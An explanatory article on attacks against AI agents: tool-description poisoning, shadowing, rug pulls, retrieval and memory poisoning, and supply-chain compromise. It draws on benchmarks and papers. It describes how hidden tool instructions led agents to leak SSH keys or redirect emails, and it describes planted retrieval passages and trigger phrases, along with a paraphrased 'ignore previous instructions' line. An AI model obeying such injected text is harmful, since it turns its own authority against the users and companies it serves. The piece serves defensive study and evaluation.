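# Tool Poisoning, RAG Poisoning, Memory Poisoning and Supply-Chain Attacks on AI Agents: How They Relate and Why They Are Classified Separately

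## What does an agent read, and who can write to it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends the model text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer email and process paperwork. For this work, agents use a lot of material that neither their users nor their developers wrote, such as tool descriptions, documents, notes from earlier sessions and software packages. Anyone who can change that material may be able to change what the agent does.

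Security researchers have names for four attacks of this kind. Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning plants content in a document store that the agent searches. Memory poisoning puts false or malicious content into the notes that an agent keeps between sessions. A supply-chain attack corrupts a third-party component, such as a package or a tool server, that developers use to build the agent. How these attacks relate depends on how software assembles the model's input and what it does with the output.

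### One step of the loop

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a useful example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how it works. The software builds a longer text, the prompt, around the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces further tokens from this sequence, and the software turns them back into text. This text is either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as running a command. If it is a tool call, the software executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces an answer for the user.

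Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, including earlier tool calls and their results, until the conversation grows too long. It then replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Before that replacement, a sentence that enters at the second step is still in the model's input at the fortieth.

A model's context is all the text it receives at one step. For example, a company might use an assistant to handle supplier invoices. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up company rules, converts currencies and sends messages to the accounts department. Its context might contain the following.

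| Part of the context | In the invoice assistant | Who ordinarily writes it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | What the assistant is for and what it must not do | The company's developers |
| User messages | "Process this morning's invoices" | A clerk in accounts |
| Tool definitions | Name, description and parameters of the currency converter and the email connector | Whoever built each tool |
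| Tool results | The text of a supplier's email | The supplier |
| Retrieved passages | A handbook page on payment approval | Staff who edit the handbook |
| Memories | A note that the clerk wants totals in euros | The assistant, in an earlier session |

The company intends its agent to take instructions only from its developers and its clerk, and to treat everything else it reads as information. Tool definitions blur this distinction. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. A description written by an outside supplier therefore ends up in the same prompt as the company's instructions. Tool descriptions are also supposed to steer the model. Anthropic advises developers to make them very detailed, including when the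 model should and should not use the tool, and calls this "by far the most important factor in tool performance".

To call a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, such as an email tool with a recipient, a subject and an attachment. The model cannot send the email itself. For a developer's own tools, Anthropic documents an arrangement in which the developer's software extracts the name and arguments, runs the tool's code on its own system and returns the result. Software can inspect or block the request before the code runs. That check does not cover what the code does once it starts, and the model's only information about that is the returned result.

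### Where the text and the code come from

Many of the tools in an agent's context come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and its latest version dates from 28 July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and people usually install and run it on their own computers (Willison, 2025, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*).

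The application that contains the agent asks each server for its list of tools. In the current Model Context Protocol specification (*Tools*, 2026), each tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the parameters, and may have a few optional fields. According to the protocol's documentation, the application merges the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model's output names a tool, the application sends the call to that tool's server and adds the result to the conversation.

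Two features of this design matter for security. First, a server's list of tools may change after the user has connected, and the server can notify the application of the change. Second, tools from different suppliers share one context. Because users routinely combine several servers, Model Context Protocol (2026) described the risk in March as a property of the session and not of any single server. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

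Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds passages from documents to the model's context. A model's training does not cover a company's handbook, and the whole handbook may be too long for the context, so the software searches for the passages relevant to the question and adds only those. It typically represents each passage as a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the query and picks the passages whose vectors are closest. For the invoice assistant, a question about a large payment might bring up the page on approval limits.

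An agent's long-term memory persists across sessions. *SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on what agents acquire at run time, describes it as a store from which an agent retrieves past experiences and general knowledge. The agent can also write to it, which is the main difference from an ordinary document collection. For example, if a clerk mentions that she wants totals in euros, the assistant can save that preference, and it will already be in the context when she starts a session the next month.

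A skill is a reusable file or folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex puts skill-based instructions into the prompt alongside the developer's own instructions. Public registries distribute skills much as app stores distribute apps. For example, the *MCP Best Practices* skill on ClawHub opens with a list of when the agent should use it and offers a one-line install command.

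Packages are libraries of code that developers use to build software, including agents. Common package managers let a package run code during installation, before anyone has used it, and Yang and colleagues note that agents routinely install packages to finish a task. Conventional software declares its dependencies before deployment, so a developer can list and check them, but an agent picks up some of its tools, documents and packages while it is working, so nobody has a complete list in advance.

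### Indirect prompt injection

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described how a third party could attack a language model, at a time when it was still common to assume that the attacker was the person typing to it. They placed instructions in content that an application was likely to read on someone else's behalf, and called the technique indirect prompt injection. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page a user had open, and even text that was invisible on the page affected the model. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that an injection could outlive the session if the application copied it into memory.

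*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

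Older software had a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries largely solved this by fixing the command beforehand and passing the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that this defence can't be applied to language models, because system instructions, emails and handbook pages reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

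Developers mark the parts of a model's input with special tags that show which text comes from the system, the user or a tool, and training is supposed to teach the model how much weight to give each. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only from their effect on the activations. They then put text that sounded like a user inside tool tags. In three of the models they tested, the text's style outweighed its tag, and the probe gave 79 to 88% probability to "user" and only 9 to 18% to "tool".

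Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe measured the least confusion about the source and 70% of the time when it measured the most.

In another of Ye and colleagues' tests, a web page with a plain fake command to upload a file of secrets succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the weakest. When the page also imitated a more trusted source of text, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70% on every model. Ye and colleagues infer that models learn to recognise familiar attacks without reliably tracking where text came from. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, date from 2025, so the percentages can't be used to judge current ones. Earlier models had the same difficulty. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models, found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the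 two apart, and reported that neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced a model that did so reliably and was still useful.

Changing the model's architecture might help it separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data (the numerical vectors that represent its tokens) so that the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without special safety training. But somebody must still decide which text counts as data. A supplier's email clearly does, while a tool description or a skill is outside text meant to guide the model, and labeling it as data would defeat that purpose.

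### Four routes to the same invoices

Suppose an attacker wants the invoice assistant to send copies of invoices to an address outside the company. The assistant already has permission to send email, so the attacker does not need to steal a password. The attacker could do this in at least four ways.

The attacker could write the description of a currency-conversion tool so that it tells the model to email each invoice to a certain address before converting the amount. A page in the company handbook, which the assistant searches, could say that this address belongs to the company's external auditor and that every invoice above a certain amount must be copied there. The assistant's memory could hold a "user preference" for sending copies to the address. Without changing anything the assistant reads, the attacker could also get a malicious update into the email connector's code, so that each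 message with an invoice attached also goes to the attacker.

An attack through the tool description, the handbook page or the stored preference works only if the text, once in the context, leads the model to produce a tool call that sends the invoice to the attacker. The attack may fail because the model carries on with its task regardless, the software refuses unknown recipients, or the clerk notices the address when asked to confirm. If it succeeds, the assistant uses its own legitimate authority for somebody who has none. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy, and David C recommends treating language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

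The connector update works without persuading the model of anything. The model requests a legitimate email to the accounts department, and the connector's code then adds the second recipient. Because nothing in the context is suspicious, even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not prevent this. An agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs commands, may not cover the connector's code either. In Codex, Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

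The invoices leave the company in each case, so the outcome is a poor basis for telling the attacks apart. The name of an attack does not settle much either. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, complains that sorting threats by type leaves out which component is vulnerable and over what period the harm unfolds. Five questions get at those things directly, and they apply to any of the four routes:

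1. Who can write the content? It could be anyone with an email account, or only someone with the right to publish a new release.
2. When does the agent read or run it? An agent may take something in at installation, at the start of every session, or only when a particular query comes up.
3. What makes it take effect? Some content has to win a search before it reaches the model, some has to change the model's output, and some merely has to execute.
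4. How long does it last? Yang and colleagues separate manipulation that ends with the session from manipulation that carries over into later ones.
5. What removes it? Ending the session, deleting a record and reinstalling a component are different repairs, and a defender who picks the wrong one leaves the attack in place.

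## What is tool poisoning, and where does the term stop?

In a tool poisoning attack, like the one with the currency converter, an attacker hides malicious instructions in a tool's definition. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) credits the company with showing that instructions hidden in a tool's description could make both Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. Claude Desktop is Anthropic's desktop application, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent.

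### The first demonstrations

The demonstration in Cursor used an MCP server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool's code was harmless, but its description followed a line about addition with instructions for the model to read a configuration file and an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter, supposedly because the tool would not work otherwise. The model was also instructed to talk about the mathematics of addition in the meantime and not to mention the files.

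When the user connected the server, Cursor requested the list of tools and put the whole description into the model's context. The user saw only that an addition tool was available. When the user then asked for a sum, the model read the files, copied their contents into the extra parameter and called the tool, which sent the contents to the server.

In this version, the stolen text travels in the tool's own argument, so the model has to call the tool. A second demonstration did not require that call. The addition tool's description claimed that, as long as the tool was present, a separate email tool had to send every message to a certain address to avoid technical problems. When the user asked the agent to email somebody, without requesting any addition, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead of to the recipient the user had named.

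The model can follow instructions in a tool's definition even if it never calls that tool. All the definitions share one context, and nothing in the format limits the instructions in a definition to the use of that tool.

This makes the attack hard to trace. If the converter's description redirects the invoice assistant's emails, any confirmation prompt the clerk sees is for the company's own email tool. The log of tool calls also shows the email tool and may not show the converter. Forbidding the assistant to run the converter doesn't help while the description stays in the context. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed all the test attacks in *MCPTox* so that a legitimate tool would do the damage. They reasoned that calls to a legitimate tool look less suspicious, and that a permission system would probably restrict a new, untrusted tool more tightly.

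### Schemas, shadowing and rug pulls

Malicious text can sit in any part of the definition that the model reads. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a server with eight variants. One of its tools supposedly verifies the user's session. The tool's main description is harmless, but the description of its only parameter contains a request for the full conversation, including any passwords and keys. Another variant contains no instruction, but the schema of its test-running tool has a default value that switches off the agent's sandbox if the agent accepts it.

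The second Cursor demonstration is an example of shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. A person who inspects the email tool will find nothing wrong with it, because the malicious text is in the description of a different tool, possibly from a different supplier.

In a rug pull, the attacker offers a harmless tool and makes it malicious after users have approved it. Rashidi's server did this with a tool for listing the files in a directory. When the client first requested the list of tools, the description was accurate. On the second request, the tool had the same name, but its description also included an instruction for the model to read the user's cloud credentials and pass them to another tool. The protocol did not require the client to ask the user for approval again. A server can notify clients when its tools change, but the notification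 only indicates that their copy is out of date, and a malicious server can choose not to send it. In a rug pull, the attacker can also change only the tool's code and leave its definition as it was.

### Narrow and wide meanings

Wang and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" narrowly, to mean malicious instructions in a tool's metadata, which influence the model before any tool has run. They treat it as a special form of indirect prompt injection and distinguish it from attacks in which the instructions arrive in a tool's results.

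Others use the term more broadly. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool outputs in the tool poisoning entry of its MCP list (MCP03). MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also includes altered tool behaviour. The definition determines which of the invoice assistant's failures count as tool poisoning.

| What goes wrong | Narrow meaning | Wide meanings |
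|---|---|---|
| The converter's description tells the model to email invoices to the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| The description of one of the converter's parameters asks for the full text of the invoice | Yes | Yes |
| The converter returns the amount along with an instruction for the model | No | Yes under OWASP's, as a tool output |
| The converter returns a false exchange rate | No | Yes under OWASP's, as a tool output |
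| An update makes the email connector copy messages to the attacker | No | Yes under MITRE ATLAS's, as altered behaviour |
| An honest email connector delivers a supplier's message that contains an instruction | No | Unclear, since the tool works properly and only the message is hostile |

The last row is a problem for the wide meaning. If every hostile tool output counts, so does every malicious email or web page that an agent reads through a tool, and "tool poisoning" becomes another name for most indirect prompt injection. Still, a company deciding whether to connect a supplier's server has good reason to consider descriptions, results and code together, because the same supplier controls all of them.

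Some experimental evidence supports treating tool descriptions separately. Wang and colleagues took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that places them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning switched on, the moved instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written specifically for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command in a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context. A description is one of many that the model read before the task began, so an effective attack there must also specify when to act and give a plausible reason. The comparison covers only one small model, with and without reasoning, but it suggests that a test of one channel is a poor guide to the other.

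Even within one research group, "tool poisoning" can refer to different attacks. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on MCP agents, uses the term for tools that return fabricated validation results, and uses "parameter poisoning" for descriptions that redirect or modify what the user asked for. Five of the six researchers who wrote *COPEX* also wrote *MCP-DPT*, a taxonomy from earlier in 2026 that defines tool poisoning as malicious instructions in a tool's description or metadata.

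Averaged over nine models, what Birhan and colleagues call tool poisoning succeeded in 26.7% of trials, parameter poisoning in 43.0%, and tool shadowing in only 0.7%. In their benchmark, "tool shadowing" means that a malicious server registers tools that stand in for legitimate ones. A reader who knows the term from the Cursor demonstration might conclude that the attack shown there hardly works, but its closest equivalent in this benchmark is parameter poisoning.

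### How often do models follow a poisoned definition?

MCPTox was the first large test of the narrow attack. Wang and colleagues collected 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models and manual checks, each pairing an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. For each case, they put the poisoned tool's definition in the system prompt next to the definitions of the server's legitimate tools, gave the model the request and recorded its tool call. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned description.

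The average success rate across 20 agents was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that only changed a parameter of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, averaging 46.7%. Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues did not count as a success because the attack was no longer stealthy.

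These results are from 2025, and the models are now old. The benchmark records the model's tool call but never runs it, so it can't show whether a client or a user would have stopped the attack. The attacks follow three templates and do not adapt to any defence. The 20 agents use only 16 different models, because four Qwen models appear twice, with and without reasoning. The paper's counts for the three templates add up to 1,497 cases, not 1,348.

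Shaikh and Montaruli ran a more realistic test in July 2026, in which the tools were executed. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The attacker's web address belonged to a server that logged every request. They combined 45 attack scenarios with 18 models and 12 ways of building an agent (11 popular frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework).

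Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. This figure uses a wide meaning of tool poisoning, since some scenarios put instructions in tool results or other channels. For the scenarios that the researchers class as direct tool poisoning through descriptions, the rate was 27.2%. The differences between models were much larger:

| Model | Attack success rate, all scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
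| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and attributed this to the models' better instruction-following. The 2026 results don't support that as a general rule. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent it. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection in its output but made the malicious call anyway.

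"Success" here covers outcomes of very different severity. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the secret to the attacker's logging server, and another 487 reached that server without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a malicious call or read the planted file, but no request reached the logging server. Most of those calls went to a tool on the malicious server that only recorded them. In a real attack, such a call could still do harm because the attacker would already have its arguments.

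The very low rates for the newest Claude models also deserve some caution. The scenarios come from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may have seen similar attacks in training. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with web pages, models that resisted a plain malicious command often obeyed one that imitated a more trusted source, so an attacker who tailored the tool description to a particular model might succeed more often than these scenarios did.

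Other 2026 measurements also vary widely between models. Birhan and colleagues' parameter poisoning succeeded in none of 15 trials against Claude Opus 4.7 and in all 15 against Gemini 3.1. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers a related protocol that lets web pages offer tools to agents. In one of its tests, an attractively worded description got Claude Opus 4.6 to call a malicious tool 38% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate for OpenAI's models rose slightly, from 72% for GPT-4o to 78% for GPT-5.4.

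Measured success rates depend as much on the test as on the model. GPT-4o followed poisoned definitions in 25.1% of runs in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), but in at least 98% in three risk categories of *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark with 32 cases. A single success rate for "tool poisoning" therefore means little without the attack texts and the criterion for success. *When the Manual Lies* also measured whether the agent completed the user's own request. In the command-execution cases, agents did so at least 97% of the time with every model, so a user would rarely have noticed anything wrong from the answer.

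### Who is supposed to check?

The frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test did little to stop the attacks. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time, and none of these setups inspected tool descriptions. Pydantic AI and AG2 did better by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks needed.

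The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on the information exactly as received. Microsoft said of its AutoGen framework that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted.

Microsoft's position is reasonable if the company has vetted the server, because a malicious server can also do damage through its code. It is less convincing for a server found in a public registry, or for one whose owner can change the definitions later. The maintainers of the MCP software development kit instead said that protection against rug pulls should come from reviewing tool calls in the application that hosts the agent. Whether that works depends on what the application shows and whether anyone reads it.

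### What approval screens show

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven client applications (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026) by connecting each one to a malicious server and trying four poisoned tools, including a close copy of the original addition tool. Five of the clients did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partially.

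In Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, the approval dialog contained all the parameters, but users had to scroll sideways to see the full values, so a stolen key at the end of a long argument could be out of view when the user clicked "Approve". In Cursor, the file-reading attack worked, and the user got no warning about the risk.

Huang and colleagues rate Cursor as the least secure client because all four attacks succeeded there. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the client, because most of the others ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 while Cursor used its default selection of models. Several of the other clients were safe because the model refused. In one of the four tests, Cursor and Cline ran a remote script only when explicitly told to, which is weak evidence of tool poisoning. The paper is also inconsistent in places, such as when it reports a 0% success rate for Claude Desktop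 in its conclusion but a partial success in its results.

Rashidi examined whether the approval screen and the model receive the same text. The texts can differ because a client prepares the text for each separately and the protocol does not require them to match. All eight of Rashidi's variants reached the text that a client would give the model. Seven were readable to anyone who saw the complete definition. The eighth used characters that a model receives but ordinary screens do not display, so the approval screen showed only a harmless label.

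This shows a gap in the protocol but doesn't show that any particular product is vulnerable. Rashidi used a simplified approval view that removes invisible characters and did not test whether a model would obey the hidden text. Shaikh and Montaruli tested invisible instructions, which succeeded in none of 209 runs. On current evidence, readable text in a description that nobody opens looks like the bigger risk.

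Even a complete and accurate screen works only if someone reads it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how people who tire of permission prompts choose "Always Allow" for a tool, a setting that then approves riskier uses of the tool without another prompt. If the clerk has done this for the email tool, a shadowing attack that changes the recipient will not trigger a prompt.

The paper proposes permissions with limits. For example, a user could let the invoice assistant email anyone within the company but require it to ask before emailing anyone else. In a study with 16 participants, people chose such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system. These results are encouraging for usability, but the study is small, and people's preferences don't show how many attacks they would catch.

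### Pinning a definition

One defence against rug pulls, called pinning, is to record exactly what the user approved. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its definition. The next time the client receives the definition, it computes the hash again and compares the two.

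Suppose the company approves the currency converter in March, when its description only explains how to convert currencies. In June the supplier adds a sentence about emailing invoices. The new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the client can withhold the definition until someone reviews the change. It has to do this before the definition enters the model's context, because the model could follow the new sentence without ever calling the converter.

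If the sentence about emailing invoices was already there in March, the client stores the hash of the malicious description, and every later comparison succeeds, including the one in June. Pinning only confirms that a definition hasn't changed since somebody approved it, so it can't detect one that was malicious from the start.

The hash has to cover the whole tool definition, because an attacker could otherwise put the new instruction in a parameter's description or a default value. The client also has to keep the hash between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli found that all 12 setups request the tool list at most once per session, so a client that discarded its hashes when a session ended would have nothing to compare the next list with. None of the 12 setups compared definitions.

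Pinning also misses changes outside the definition. If the email connector's code starts copying messages to an attacker while its description stays the same, the hashes still match. They also match if the converter starts returning false rates or adding instructions to its results. Honest suppliers will sometimes trigger alerts too, when they improve their descriptions. Showing the reviewer only the sentences that changed would help, but somebody still has to judge them.

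### Scanning descriptions

A scanner could in principle catch a description that was malicious from the start. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that checks for instruction-like patterns (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

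The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The check for instruction patterns made every detection. In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the malicious text was outside the description, for example in a tool result. In others, the description presented the malicious action as a policy or was in a language other than English. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time.

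Shadowing attacks are hard to detect because legitimate descriptions can also include instructions about other tools. Of the nine harmless descriptions that were flagged, six were flagged because they mentioned another tool, typically to tell the model to use that one instead. Anthropic asks developers to include this kind of guidance. At a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, an agent with 40 harmless tools would produce about three false alarms.

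Rashidi tested a keyword filter that flags a description only if it contains both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as "password". The filter missed four of the eight variants: the request in the parameter description, the dangerous default value, the tools with familiar names and the invisible text. It flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions, but Rashidi wrote those by hand, so Shaikh and Montaruli's sample from real servers is the better guide to false alarms.

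A language model can check descriptions for meaning instead of matching words. Birhan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a guard that examined each tool definition at registration and each tool result before it reached the agent's model. Across four models, the guard reduced the average success rate of parameter poisoning only from 55% to 50%. Attacks using descriptions that led the model to first make unnecessary calls to other tools succeeded 75% of the time with or without the guard.

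These figures come from a single run of five scenarios per model, so one different outcome would change a model's rate by 20 percentage points. They are too rough to rank guards, but they provide no evidence that a model-based scanner solves the problem. Some legitimate tools need another tool to run first. To recognise a false requirement, the guard would need information about how the tools work and what the company wants from them, but the attacker wrote the description that is supposed to provide it.

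## How does RAG poisoning work, and when does it select a tool?

RAG poisoning corrupts the documents that an agent searches, as with the handbook page that gives a false address for the auditor. The definition of a connected tool is often in the context even when the task doesn't need it. By contrast, a handbook page reaches the model only if the search retrieves it, so the attacker first has to make it rank high enough among the stored documents.

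### How the search ranks passages

A program called an encoder computes the lists of numbers, or embeddings, that the search compares. It usually processes each passage once, when someone adds it to the store. When a query arrives, the software scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the query's.

A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 3) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. It is about 0.71 in this example. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

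The software then adds the k highest-scoring passages to the context, where k is a number the developers choose. This is called top-k retrieval. The score depends only on the text, not on whether the passage is true, who wrote it or whether anyone approved it.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng et al., 2024) derives two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage must rank among the k passages retrieved for the attacker's target query. Under the generation condition, the passage must lead the model to produce the attacker's answer once it is in the context. For an agent, the "answer" can also be an action, such as a call to the email tool.

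Suppose the invoice assistant uses k = 3 and searches the handbook with the question "Who must get a copy of an invoice above €10,000?" The scores below are invented.

| Handbook passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage: the same question, followed by "The external auditor" and the attacker's address | 0.93 | None | 1 |
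| Approval limits for large invoices | 0.84 | 1 | 2 |
| How to file supplier invoices | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| The external auditor's real contact details | 0.76 | 3 | 4 |
| Travel expenses | 0.35 | 4 | 5 |

The planted passage ranks first and pushes the auditor's real contact details down to fourth, outside the context. The only address the model has for the auditor is therefore the wrong one. With k = 4, the context would contain both addresses, and the model might notice the conflict or use either one.

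The attacker can fail on either condition. A planted passage with a vague heading might score 0.70 and never reach the model. A passage that only repeated the question would score close to 1 and rank first, but it would not give the model a false address.

### False answers from collections of millions

Zou and colleagues built each planted text in two parts. To meet the generation condition, they had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting a false answer to a chosen question, for example that Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI. They then asked a model the question with this text as its only context, and had GPT-4 write another version if the model did not give the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. To meet the retrieval condition, they put the question in front of the text, which made the text more similar to the question and so more likely to be retrieved.

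This attacker needs very little knowledge. In what Zou and colleagues call the black-box setting, the attacker can add texts to the collection but cannot read it, and cannot query the search software or the model that answers the questions. Zou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the encoder and can adjust the wording to raise the similarity score. The adjusted texts generally ranked higher but didn't consistently produce more false answers, perhaps because the adjustments garbled some of the meaning.

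The researchers chose 100 questions for each of three public collections and added five texts per question. The table shows how often the black-box attack produced the false answer.

| Collection | Texts in the collection | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Agent that chooses its own searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% | 52% |

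Secondary accounts of this experiment can differ considerably from the original paper. Yang and colleagues' survey, for example, reports 70% success after poisoning 0.1% of the collection. Even in the smallest collection, 0.1% would be almost 2,700 texts, more than 500 times as many as Zou and colleagues added for each question.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, which slightly overstates the success rate. For example, one of GPT-4's answers attributed the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

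A larger collection offered hardly any protection. On a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded for 94 to 100% of the questions. This makes sense because passages that don't resemble the question don't affect the planted text's rank.

The number of planted texts matters much more. The software retrieved five passages per question, so the five planted texts usually filled every place and left the model no correct passage to compare them with. When only one of the five retrieved passages was malicious, the attack succeeded 44 to 54% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 78 to 84% when three were. An attacker who adds a single page to a company handbook is closer to the one-in-five case. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies attackers who can add only one text per query, and reports that its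 two attacks outperformed earlier ones.

The success rates were also lower for the agent, which ran in a loop and wrote its own search queries, but the attack still worked more than half the time. The agent's queries may not have matched the question that the attacker put at the start of each text, though Zou and colleagues don't test this explanation.

A company that tested its assistant on hundreds of typical requests would be unlikely to notice the planted texts. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions of the poisoned Natural Questions collection, the search returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

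All of these models are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The retrieval half of the attack depends on the encoder and the text, so a better answering model does not prevent it. The generation half could succeed more or less often with newer models, which may be better at spotting contradictions but are still supposed to rely on the documents they receive.

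### A phrase that triggers an agent

In Zou and colleagues' attack, the attacker must choose each target question in advance. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the question with a trigger, a short phrase that activates the attack whenever it appears in a query. It also targets actions instead of factual answers, and tests the attack on agents for driving, question answering and health records.

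These agents searched a store of examples, such as earlier situations paired with the action taken. They retrieved the examples most similar to the current query, and the model used them as a guide for its next action. Chen and colleagues added a few malicious examples whose queries contained the trigger. For the driving agent, the paired action could be a sudden stop.

The difficult part is finding a phrase that makes very different queries retrieve the same malicious examples. Chen and colleagues searched for a phrase that minimises the sum

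uniqueness loss + λ × compactness loss.

The uniqueness loss falls as queries with the trigger move further from ordinary queries in the embedding space. The compactness loss falls as queries with the trigger move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Minimising their sum moves these queries into a small region of their own, where the nearest examples are the malicious ones. The search changed the trigger one token at a time, favouring replacements that kept the query readable and made the attacker's action more likely. Queries without the trigger stay where they were, so the agent still handles them normally.

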